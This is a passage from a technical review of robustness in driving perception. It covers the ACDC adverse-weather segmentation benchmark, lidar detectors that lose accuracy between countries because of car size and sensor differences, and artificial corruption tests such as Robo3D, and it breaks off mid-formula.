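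*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 labelled images, of which 1,006 show night scenes and 1,000 each show fog, rain and snow. It uses 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Such images are rare in general driving datasets. Among the 10,000 BDD100K images with segmentation labels, the team found only 1,346 in any of the four conditions.

Every ACDC image is paired with one taken at the same place in clear daylight. The team drove its routes in both conditions and logged GPS positions. An algorithm aligned the two GPS tracks as whole sequences instead of matching each position separately.

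Annotators first labelled the adverse image by itself, then used the clear partner image to fill in or correct what they had been unable to make out. In one example, they labelled a patch of ground "road" only at the second stage, because the clear image showed what was there. The dataset also includes a mask of the regions whose content was uncertain in the adverse image.

This works well for roads, kerbs, buildings and signs, which stay in place between drives, but less well for people and moving cars, because the clear image shows different ones. If a pedestrian is invisible in the dark, the clear image can't reveal them, and a model isn't penalized for missing them. Seeing Through Fog has the same weakness.

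An extended version of the dataset adds labels for 1,503 of the matching images taken in clear conditions and also supports object detection. It has 8,012 images, including all the matching clear ones.

Matched scenes help separate the effects of weather from those of location. If a model trained in one city does badly on foggy images from another, the cause could be the fog or the buildings. When a foggy image and a clear one show the same street, most of the difference between them comes from weather and light. The match is imperfect because traffic changes between drives, and the season can too. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but outside it at night and in clear weather, so only the night images share a camera position with their clear-weather counterparts.

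### A score that rewards justified doubt

Ordinary IoU treats a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. ACDC therefore has a second task, in which a model must also give each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. The scorer picks a threshold and treats every pixel below it as one that the model declined to label. For each class, it then computes

$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

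TI counts the declined pixels that lie in the mask of uncertain regions, and FI counts the declined pixels that annotators could identify from the adverse image. The final score, AUIoU, is the average of the results at many thresholds.

Suppose a person covers 100 pixels, 30 of them in deep shadow, and a model labels the shadowed pixels wrongly. If it assigns full confidence to every pixel, it scores 0.70. If it marks exactly those 30 pixels as uncertain, it scores 1.00. If it also marks 20 clearly visible pixels as uncertain, its score falls to 0.80.

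Sakaridis and colleagues tested how much good confidence estimates could raise the score. When they gave DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network from 2018, the true mask as its confidence map, its score rose from 59.2 to 67.1 at night, but only from 73.5 to 75.0 in rain. Using the network's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class, gave 59.1 at night, no better than setting confidence to full everywhere. A separate network they trained to predict the mask did slightly worse than constant full confidence (52.0 against 53.0 over all conditions).

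### Clear-weather models on ACDC

Most experiments start from Cityscapes, whose 5,000 finely labelled images were taken in 50 cities, in daytime and good weather. The table shows mIoU on ACDC's test set for three networks, each trained once on Cityscapes and once on all of ACDC's training images.

| Network and training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
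| DeepLabv2, ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| RefineNet, ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Night is the worst condition in every row and rain the mildest. The same is true of the other two Cityscapes-trained networks in the paper.

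HRNet, the newest of the three, scores 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 35.3 on ACDC, below the much older DeepLabv2. Yet after training on ACDC, it is the best of the three. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to Cityscapes. To support this, they trained it on both datasets, and it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

The averages hide large differences between classes. These are the IoUs of the Cityscapes-trained RefineNet for seven of the 19 classes:

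| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 93.9 | 0.1 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| Terrain (grass, soil) | 35.4 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| Vegetation | 71.1 | 44.2 | 89.4 | 71.3 |
| Traffic sign | 55.2 | 25.5 | 57.9 | 57.7 |
| Truck | 42.0 | 6.8 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| Car | 72.7 | 57.4 | 80.5 | 77.0 |
| Person | 27.4 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

A network trained on Cityscapes barely recognises sky at night or terrain in snow. The sky in Cityscapes is always bright and the grass is never white, so the network can learn to rely on these colours. Training on images from the same condition mostly fixes this. DeepLabv3+'s score on night sky rose from 6.6 to 84.2 after training on night images, and its score on terrain in snow rose from 4.1 to 47.0 after training on snow images. Its score on trucks at night rose only from 0.9 to 8.3, perhaps because ACDC contains so few of them.

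Sky counts for one nineteenth of the mIoU, although a car can drive safely without recognising it. Sky accounts for 5 points of the 24-point gap between RefineNet's scores in rain and at night. People are harder to segment in fog than at night, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to distant people being small as well as low in contrast.

### How much of the loss is due to weather

HRNet scores 45.1 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes. Training on ACDC recovers 39.7 of those points, leaving a gap of 5.4. In the day-and-night experiment on BDD100K, the mismatch in training data explained only 1.7 of 7.0 points. That experiment measured detection, however, and its day and night images came from the same collection of dashcam videos. ACDC differs from Cityscapes in more than weather, so training on it also adapts a network to new streets and a new camera.

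Cross-tests by Sakaridis and colleagues cast doubt on their argument that location has no effect, since both datasets come from central Europe. They trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
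| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on rain images alone raises the night score from 25.0 to 46.0, about 60% of the gain from training on night images, which raises it to 59.2. For fog, rain and snow, training on the best of the other conditions recovers between 75% and 85% of the gain. The network may be adapting to ACDC's camera, streets and labelling, or training on any bad weather may teach it to rely less on colour and fine texture. The table can't separate these explanations, but the drop in score from Cityscapes to ACDC is not purely a measure of weather.

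The labelled clear images of the same streets allow a better comparison. *A novel unsupervised domain adaptation method for semantic segmentation models* describes CISS, which adapts a network from Cityscapes to unlabelled target images. CISS reaches 78.1 on ACDC's clear test images and 69.6 on the adverse ones. The 8.5-point difference is a more plausible estimate of the loss from bad weather and darkness than HRNet's 45 points, though CISS adapted a separate network to each set.

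### Adapting with unlabelled images

Unlabelled bad-weather images are easy to collect, since anyone with a dashcam can record them. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled images from one condition and unlabelled images from another. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods for adapting DeepLabv2 from Cityscapes to ACDC. Most did no better than the unadapted network, which scored 38.0, and some did worse.

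The best method, FDA, reached 45.7. It splits images into spatial frequencies and replaces the strengths of the lowest ones in a Cityscapes image with those from an ACDC image. The labelled street keeps its shapes, so its labels stay valid, but it takes on the overall brightness and colour of a night or fog image. DeepLabv2 scored higher, at 47.1, after training on just 100 labelled ACDC images.

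Adaptation can also make a network much worse at recognising a class it previously handled well. In rain, DeepLabv2 has an IoU of 82.0 for sky before adaptation and 4.3 after adaptation with a method called MRNet. MRNet trains partly on the network's own predictions for the unlabelled images, so if the network confuses sky with something else early on, further training can reinforce the error.

The matched clear images reduce this risk by giving the network an easier view of the same place. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) warps the clear image's features to align with the adverse image's. It then trains the network to make each adverse patch's features more similar to those of its clear counterpart than to those of other adverse patches. The full method, which uses no ACDC labels, scores 67.2 on ACDC's validation images, compared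 with 60.1 when this training step is left out.

### Better networks and pretrained encoders

HyperAI's *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*, a leaderboard compiled from papers, shows that scores have since risen. DACS, which also uses DeepLabv2, scores 41.2. DAFormer replaces that network with a transformer and changes the training recipe. It scores 55.4, about the same as DeepLabv2 trained with all of ACDC's labels. Adding Refign, which uses the matched clear images to correct the network's predictions, raises DAFormer's score to 65.5. Refign with HRDA, a design that handles fine detail better, reaches 72.1.

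The two highest scores on the leaderboard, 78.8 for SoMA and 77.6 for Rein, come from methods built on large pretrained encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features. The usual choice is DINOv2, which was pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, many from the web. Rein keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains small modules added between its layers. SoMA splits each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and adjusts only those with the smallest singular values, so the main components preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. Both methods are designed for domain generalization, in which the segmentation model trains without any images from the target conditions.

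SoMA scores 3.8 points above the HRNet trained on ACDC's labels in 2021, so the gap has closed by that measure. Most of the rise came from better networks and adaptation methods, and SoMA's pretrained encoder raised the score from 72.1, set by Refign with HRDA, to 78.8. But that HRNet is an old baseline, and a fairer one would be SoMA's encoder trained on ACDC's labels, which might score well above 78.8. The encoder has also very probably seen snow and night streets during pretraining, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar conditions. The leaderboard also gives one number for all four conditions, which can hide a poor score at night.

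Later work has largely kept this approach. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, attributes significant progress to the switch to large pretrained models but considers the research still at an early stage. *Causal-Tune* (2025) filters DINOv2's features by frequency during fine-tuning. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines DINOv2 with CLIP, a model that links images to text. *Causal-Tune* tests on ACDC's 406 validation images, about 100 per condition, so its scores don't belong in the same ranking as results from the 2,000 test images.

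The gap is still wide when the classes change along with the weather. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) trains models on seven Cityscapes classes and tests them on all 19 in ACDC, with the twelve new classes given only by name. The best result is an mIoU of 44.6, averaging 73.5 on the seven familiar classes and 27.7 on the new ones. Trains score 2.7 and riders 7.0.

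### Do detectors rank the conditions the same way?

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. They kept four classes (car, bus, truck and person) and measured AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The table gives the clear-weather AP and the relative drop in each condition.

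| Detector | Clear AP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

The paper records any improvement as a drop of zero. DETR's clear-weather score is so low that it was probably poorly trained, so its large drops don't show what transformer detectors can do.

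Night is again the worst condition by a wide margin. YOLO11m loses 22% of its AP for cars and 35% for people. For people, its recall falls from 0.55 in clear weather to 0.36 at night, while its precision hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.74. The detector therefore misses more people in the dark, but its detections are about as likely to be correct. The larger losses for buses and trucks, 78% and 91%, are measured on only 57 buses and 22 trucks. These two classes make up half of the average, so the overall drop of 54% is also uncertain.

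Mahin and colleagues describe their design as isolating the effect of weather, but the clear test images come from the United States and the others from Switzerland, and no detector was trained on ACDC to give an upper bound for comparison. The clear images also contain about 11 labelled cars each, compared with about 4 in the foggy ones, so emptier roads could be offsetting a real loss in performance, as in Seeing Through Fog.

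The conditions other than night rank differently for detection than for segmentation. Rain is the mildest condition for every Cityscapes-trained segmentation network, but the second worst for four of the five detectors. Fog has almost no effect on the detectors. An error in the data may explain part of the difference, because the study lists 1,661 rainy images and ACDC has only 1,000. But other detectors show a similar pattern. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Domain Adaptive Object Detection on ACDC (test)*, the detector DT-G, which was adapted to the target images, scores 68.6 in fog, 56.8 in snow, 39.0 in rain and 36.4 at night.

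The choice of classes explains some of the difference. Sky, buildings and vegetation raise segmentation scores in rain, but detectors ignore them. RefineNet's IoU for buses is lowest in rain, at 22.9. Cars don't fit this explanation, since RefineNet segments them best in rain, while YOLO11m loses 6% of its AP for cars in rain and none in snow. The scoring rules may matter here, because distant cars, which a raindrop can easily hide, count for more in detection than in segmentation.

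## New countries and new sensors: detectors trained in Germany and tested in the United States

A lidar detector can lose most of its score, even in clear daylight, when tested in a country with larger cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained detectors on five driving datasets and tested each one on all five. On American roads, the detector trained in Germany found many of the cars but drew boxes too small to count as correct. The datasets also use different lidars, and later studies tried to measure the effect of the sensor separately.

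### Five datasets and 25 scores

| Dataset | Place | Lidar | Mean car (length × width × height) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | One, 64 beams | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 m |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | Two stacked, 32 beams each | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 m |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | One, 32 beams | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 m |
| Lyft Level 5 | Palo Alto | One with 40 or 64 beams, two with 40 | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 m |
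| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | Five | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 m |

Wang and colleagues converted the other four datasets to KITTI's format and kept only objects within 70 metres and in the front camera's view. They trained two detectors: PointRCNN, which works on individual lidar points, and PIXOR, which works on an overhead grid. The next table shows PointRCNN's 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars that are at most partly hidden.

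| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

All detectors in a column are tested on the same data, so a harder test set can't explain the differences between their scores. On Waymo's recordings, the detector trained in Germany scores 12.3 and the one trained on Waymo scores 67.9, a loss of 55.6 points. The loss is almost identical when a detector trained on Waymo is tested on the German recordings. Between Lyft and Waymo, both recorded in the United States, the loss is 12 to 15 points.

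KITTI is the worst training set for nuScenes and Waymo, and the second worst, after nuScenes, for Argoverse and Lyft. KITTI has the smallest cars, but it also has only 3,712 training frames, compared with 11,000 to 13,100 in the others. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from having less data.

### Boxes around the right cars, but too small

A lidar usually hits only the sides of a car that face it. The detector has to estimate where the far side is from the cars in its training data, and if those were small, it tends to draw small boxes. Suppose it centres a box of KITTI's mean size exactly on a car of Waymo's mean size, with the correct heading. The box lies entirely inside the car's true box, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes:

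$$\text{IoU} = \frac{3.89 \times 1.62 \times 1.53}{4.80 \times 2.11 \times 1.79} = \frac{9.64}{18.13} \approx 0.53$$

At an overlap threshold of 0.7, this counts as both a missed car and a false detection. The overlap seen from above, which ignores height, is 0.62 and also fails. A box 11% too small in length, width and height is already at the limit.

Two experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. In the first, Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI. Below about 0.4, the detectors trained elsewhere scored about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were detecting the same cars but placing the boxes less accurately.

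In the second test, they gave every roughly correct box (IoU above 0.2) the true size of its car and left its position and heading unchanged. The German-trained detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0. The Waymo-trained detector's score also rose, from 67.9 to 74.4, leaving a gap of 11.4 points. By this measure, wrong box sizes account for about four fifths of the original gap on Waymo, around 60% on Argoverse and Lyft, and 44% on nuScenes.

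Detectors can also get box sizes wrong when cars in the two datasets are similar in size. Mean car sizes in nuScenes and Lyft are nearly the same, but the detector trained on nuScenes scores 25.0 on Lyft and gains 20 points when its predicted box sizes are replaced with the true ones. This is probably because nuScenes has far fewer lidar points per car, so the detector never learned to fit boxes precisely.

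### Correcting for the size of local cars

If the mean car size in the new place is known, a simple correction is possible without any labelled recordings from there. Wang and colleagues first compute the difference between the two means:

$$\Delta = (l, w, h)_{\text{new}} - (l, w, h)_{\text{old}}$$

The average car in Waymo is 0.91 metres longer, 0.49 metres wider and 0.26 metres taller than the average car in KITTI. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a method they call statistical normalization. They add these differences to every car's box in the KITTI training set, stretch the lidar points inside to fit, and continue training on the altered scenes, so the detector learns from German streets with American-sized cars.

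They compared it with adding $\Delta$ directly to the detector's output boxes and with training the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table gives the scores of the KITTI-trained detector.

| Test set | No correction | Output boxes enlarged | Training cars enlarged | Ten labelled scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 7.9 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
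| nuScenes | 8.3 | 6.8 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 17.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.3 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |

Enlarging the cars in the training data recovers between 61% and 73% of the lost accuracy. Enlarging the detector's output boxes instead mostly lowers accuracy, because the detector already draws somewhat larger boxes around larger cars and adding the full size difference makes them too big. Using ten labelled scenes works about as well as the size correction.

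The correction only helps where car sizes differ between the datasets. When a detector trained on nuScenes is tested on Lyft, the correction lowers its score from 25.0 to 24.5. Wang and colleagues expected it to help less with pedestrians, because they are about 1.75 metres tall in both KITTI and Waymo.

### How much of the size difference is labelling

Wang and colleagues also tried the correction with car sales figures, which anyone can get without recording any driving data. The average car sold measured 5.15 × 1.93 × 1.75 metres in the United States and 4.40 × 1.79 × 1.49 metres in Germany. With these figures, the KITTI-trained detector scored 47.6 on Lyft, not far below its 53.1 with the dataset's own means. On Waymo it scored only 22.9, compared with 49.4 using that dataset's means.

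The main discrepancy is in width. According to sales figures, American and German cars differ by about 15 centimetres, but the boxes in Waymo and KITTI differ by 49. Waymo's boxes are wider on average than the cars Americans buy, and KITTI's are narrower than the cars Germans buy. This may be partly because KITTI dates from 2011 and the sales figures are newer. But the two datasets may also differ in how annotators draw a box, or in which vehicles they count as cars. If so, part of the apparent effect of larger American cars comes from labelling.

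Datasets define their classes differently. Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as one class, so a detector trained on it tends to report trucks as cars and produces false positives on other datasets. Argoverse classes the Ford F-Series, a large pickup, as a car, while nuScenes classes some of them as trucks. *ST3D* (2021), a study of adaptation between datasets, notes that Lyft's labelling rules differ from those of KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* found the same kind of problem in camera datasets.

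### How many beams hit a pedestrian

A spinning lidar sends out its beams at fixed vertical angles. An object of height $h$ at distance $d$ spans a vertical angle of $2\arctan(h/2d)$, and dividing this by the spacing between beams gives the number of beams that hit it. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres spans 2.4°. Six beams hit the pedestrian if the lidar has 64 beams about 0.4° apart, as in KITTI, but only about two do with the 1.33° spacing of a common 32-beam lidar. Neighbouring beams of the 32-beam lidar are 93 centimetres apart at 40 metres, and two short rows of points could equally well come from a post or a bush.

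Sparse data reduces accuracy at longer range even when a detector is trained and tested on the same dataset. On nuScenes, PointRCNN's bird's-eye-view AP falls from 73.2 within 30 metres to 17.1 between 30 and 50 metres. On Waymo, which has about ten times as many points per car, it falls only from 90.4 to 87.5.

The sensor used at test time seems to matter more than the one used for training. The nuScenes-trained detector scores 30.8 on Waymo, almost ten points more than on nuScenes. The datasets also differ in their streets and labels, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) reached the same conclusion with a dataset that isolates the effect of the lidar. Detection improved when the test data had more lidar points per object, whichever lidar had supplied the training data. However, for a car with a low-resolution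 lidar, training on data from that lidar works better than training on data from a higher-resolution one. Early experiments with weather in the same study showed a similar pattern.

Other researchers isolate the sensor's effect artificially. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) simulates six types of lidar in identical scenes. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) deletes beams from KITTI's recordings, so the streets, cars and labels stay the same. It trains one network on the full point clouds and a second, identical one on the thinned clouds, and trains the second to reproduce the first's internal features around likely objects. It makes large reductions in steps, from 64 beams to 32 and then to 16. This clearly worked better than using the original detector unchanged.

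Point density also complicates Wang and colleagues' main finding. PointRCNN resamples its input so that every scene has the same number of points, which hides part of the difference between sensors. PIXOR doesn't resample, and when trained on Waymo it scored 10.0 on KITTI in bird's-eye view, against 72.8 when trained on KITTI. When Wang and colleagues resampled its input in the same way, the score rose to 23.8. Car size may therefore account for less of the loss in detectors that are more sensitive to point density.

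### Self-training on unlabelled recordings

*ST3D* uses unlabelled recordings from the new place. It first trains a detector on labelled data from the old place, randomly enlarging and shrinking the cars. The detector then draws boxes around cars in the new recordings and estimates each box's IoU with the true object. Boxes with an estimate of at least 0.6 become training labels. The method ignores regions with estimates between 0.25 and 0.6, since they may or may not contain a car, and discards boxes below 0.25. After further training, the detector produces new labels, and the process repeats.

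The table gives 3D AP for cars with SECOND-IoU, a version of the SECOND detector, at a threshold of 0.7.

| Shift | No adaptation | Size correction | ST3D | ST3D with size correction | Trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 21.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
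| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 34.9 |

When a detector is trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, self-training and the size correction together let it match a detector trained on KITTI's labels. Much of the improvement again comes from accounting for car size. Randomly scaling the cars in training, without self-training, raises the score from 27.5 to 54.7, while self-training without the scaling reaches only 34.8.

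When a detector moves from Waymo's dense point clouds to the sparse ones of nuScenes, *ST3D* recovers only 17% of the lost accuracy. Even the detector trained on nuScenes scores just 34.9. Much of the missing accuracy is therefore probably impossible to recover with any training method, as with lidar in dense fog. Self-training can also lower the score, as it did when Wei and colleagues applied *ST3D* to their thinned KITTI recordings, which differed from the originals only in the number of beams.

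Results for cars have since improved. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a score of 70.2 from nuScenes to KITTI, close to the 73.5 for a detector trained on KITTI. For cyclists, at a threshold of 0.5, the same method scores 25.7, far below the 60.3 for a detector trained on KITTI. The size correction lowers the cyclist score from 11.1 to 5.7.

### Moving the camera or the lidar

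The same software may have to run on a hatchback and a delivery van, with sensors at different heights. For a single camera, the effect follows from geometry. On a flat road, a camera at height $H$ with a focal length of $f$ pixels sees the point where a car's tyres touch the ground

$$v = \frac{fH}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon. With $f = 1{,}000$ and $H = 1.5$ metres, a car 30 metres away touches the ground 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera moves up to 2 metres, the distance in the image becomes 67 pixels. A network that learned the relation at 1.5 metres would place the car at 22.5 metres, a quarter too close. Tilting the original camera by 1° shifts the image by about 17 pixels, which would change the estimate to 22 or 46 metres depending on the direction. Real networks also use other cues, such as a car's apparent size, so the errors may be smaller than this calculation suggests.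 Correcting for the known camera position before the image reaches the network should remove much of the problem.

A lidar measures distance directly, so software can subtract a change in its height. But the beams of a higher lidar hit more roofs and fewer sides, and its blind spots move. *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (2024) compared arrangements of several lidars and found that mounting them at different heights helps, because they capture more of the sides of objects. Some of the arrangements that did best in clean conditions did notably worse than others in adverse conditions.

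A 2025 competition tested detectors on lidar positions they had not trained on. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *GBlobs* (2025) describes the data, a set of 18,000 simulated scenes. Competitors had four lidar arrangements for training and validation, and the test used six new ones. The baseline detector scored an AP of 60.5, averaged over classes, and the best entry scored 78.4. These scores show how much the methods improved on the baseline, but without scores on the familiar arrangements, we can't tell how much accuracy the detectors lost on the new ones.

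The scoring is also more lenient than in Wang and colleagues' study. It follows the nuScenes rule, which matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, so a box of the wrong size can still count as correct. Every entry estimated headings poorly, with average errors of 61° to 76°, compared with about 90° for random guesses.

### From cars to drones and walking robots

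The viewpoint changes most when the lidar is put on a different kind of machine. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* provides 51,545 labelled frames recorded with a 64-beam lidar on a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. The car rolls and pitches by less than 5°, while the other two tilt by up to 20°. At a distance of 20 metres, even a 5° tilt moves an object up or down by 1.7 metres relative to the sensor, about the height of a car.

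At a threshold of 0.7, PV-RCNN trained only on the car's recordings has a 3D AP of 56.6 on the car, 39.7 on the drone and 22.9 on the walking robot. The scores measured from above are 63.3, 60.1 and 45.2. So on the drone, the detector still places most objects in the correct horizontal position but gets their vertical position or height wrong.

The three machines recorded different routes, so viewpoint may not explain the whole loss. Even a PV-RCNN trained on the walking robot's own recordings scored only 40.2 on them, though it had less training data. In the same experiments, the detector trained on the car's recordings scored 26.8 on the robot's, and adapting it raised this to 44.3, higher than the detector trained on the robot's own labels. The adaptation randomly tilts the training scenes, rotates the robot's point clouds back to level at the height of a car's sensor, and then self-trains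 on them while aligning the network's features.

The 2025 competition included this task as well. On Kong and colleagues' leaderboard for the walking robot, the winning entry had an AP of 64.2 for cars at a threshold of 0.5 and 25.4 at 0.7. As with the German-trained detector on American roads, many of the boxes were on real cars but did not fit them closely enough for the higher threshold.

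## Changing one condition at a time: artificial corruptions and simulated driving

When a detector scores lower on night recordings than on day recordings, darkness may not be the only cause, because the night drives also have different traffic, often different streets, and sometimes, as in ACDC, a different camera position. To isolate one cause, researchers have to change the input themselves, either by editing a recorded image or point cloud or by running driving software in a simulator and changing the weather or time of day there. If everything else stays the same, the change explains the whole drop in the score. But the fog or darkness is artificial, and a model may lose more or less accuracy in real conditions.

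Edited images also keep the labels that annotators drew on the clear originals. A car that artificial fog hides completely still counts as a miss, whereas annotators would not have drawn a box for it in Seeing Through Fog. Artificial tests can therefore show larger drops in accuracy than real recordings, even when the fog is equally thick.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard artificial test for detectors. It uses 15 corruptions, automatic edits that degrade an image, from an earlier test for image classifiers. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every test image has 75 corrupted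 versions.

The main score is the mean performance under corruption,

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{1}{5} \sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the AP on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing mPC by the AP on clean images gives the relative performance, rPC. Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to stand in for conditions that nobody planned for.

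| Detector | Test images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, larger encoder | COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

Faster R-CNN keeps only a third of its score on street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues attribute this to the many small objects in Cityscapes. The Pascal VOC ratio may look better partly because that dataset uses a looser overlap rule, but COCO and Cityscapes both use the stricter one.

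In the three COCO rows, how robust a detector looks depends on whether we measure the share of its score it keeps or the points it loses. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector in the study, seems far more robust than the basic Faster R-CNN because it keeps 65% of its score instead of 50%, but both lose about 18 points. Better encoders raised the clean and corrupted scores by similar amounts, which improves the ratio without reducing the number of points lost.

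How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness change the whole image but preserve its local structure, so detectors still perform fairly well. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels, but it changes them drastically and harms detection much more.

### Training on images with the texture of paintings

Detectors rely heavily on texture, which noise, blur and snow all disturb. To reduce this reliance, Michaelis and colleagues copied each training image and gave the copy the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The shapes of cars and people mostly survive, so the labels still apply. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on the ordinary images, on the stylized copies, and on both combined.

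The table gives AP for each version. For the BDD100K tests, the detectors trained only on daytime or clear-weather images from that dataset.

| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | Cityscapes, thickest artificial fog | BDD100K, day | BDD100K, night | BDD100K, clear | BDD100K, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 30.0 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 23.6 |
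| Stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 24.2 |

Combined training barely lowers the detector's score on clean images. It recovers 5.0 of the 24.2 points lost to the corruptions and 7.5 of the 17.7 lost in artificial fog. It recovers much less in real conditions, 1.0 of 8.5 points at night and 0.6 of 4.2 in snow. Real rain lowered the ordinary detector's score by only 0.2 points, probably because many of the "rainy" images show a wet road and no falling rain.

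Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial conditions and robustness to real ones are connected. All the gains are in the same direction, but those under real conditions are small, and each weather test has only 725 images. The largest gain among their "natural" conditions is in fog, which is simulated. BDD100K's validation set contains only 13 foggy images, too few for a real test.

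### Robo3D: the same idea for lidar

Noise and blur of the photographic kind make no sense for a point cloud, so lidar needs its own corruptions. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, defined eight, each at three severities:

- **Weather.** Fog, snow and wet ground. The fog follows the same equations as Hahner and colleagues' simulation.
- **Outside disturbances.** Motion blur, which shifts every point by a small random amount, and missing beams, as when dust or insects cover part of the sensor.
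- **Sensor faults.** Crosstalk from other vehicles' lidars, missing echoes from dark-coloured vehicles, and a switch to a sensor with fewer beams.

They applied these to the validation sets of KITTI, SemanticKITTI (which labels individual points), nuScenes and Waymo, producing about 476,000 corrupted point clouds, and tested 34 detection and segmentation models.

Their main measure compares a model's errors with those of a fixed baseline. For corruption $i$, with accuracy $\text{Acc}_{i,l}$ at severity $l$, the corruption error is

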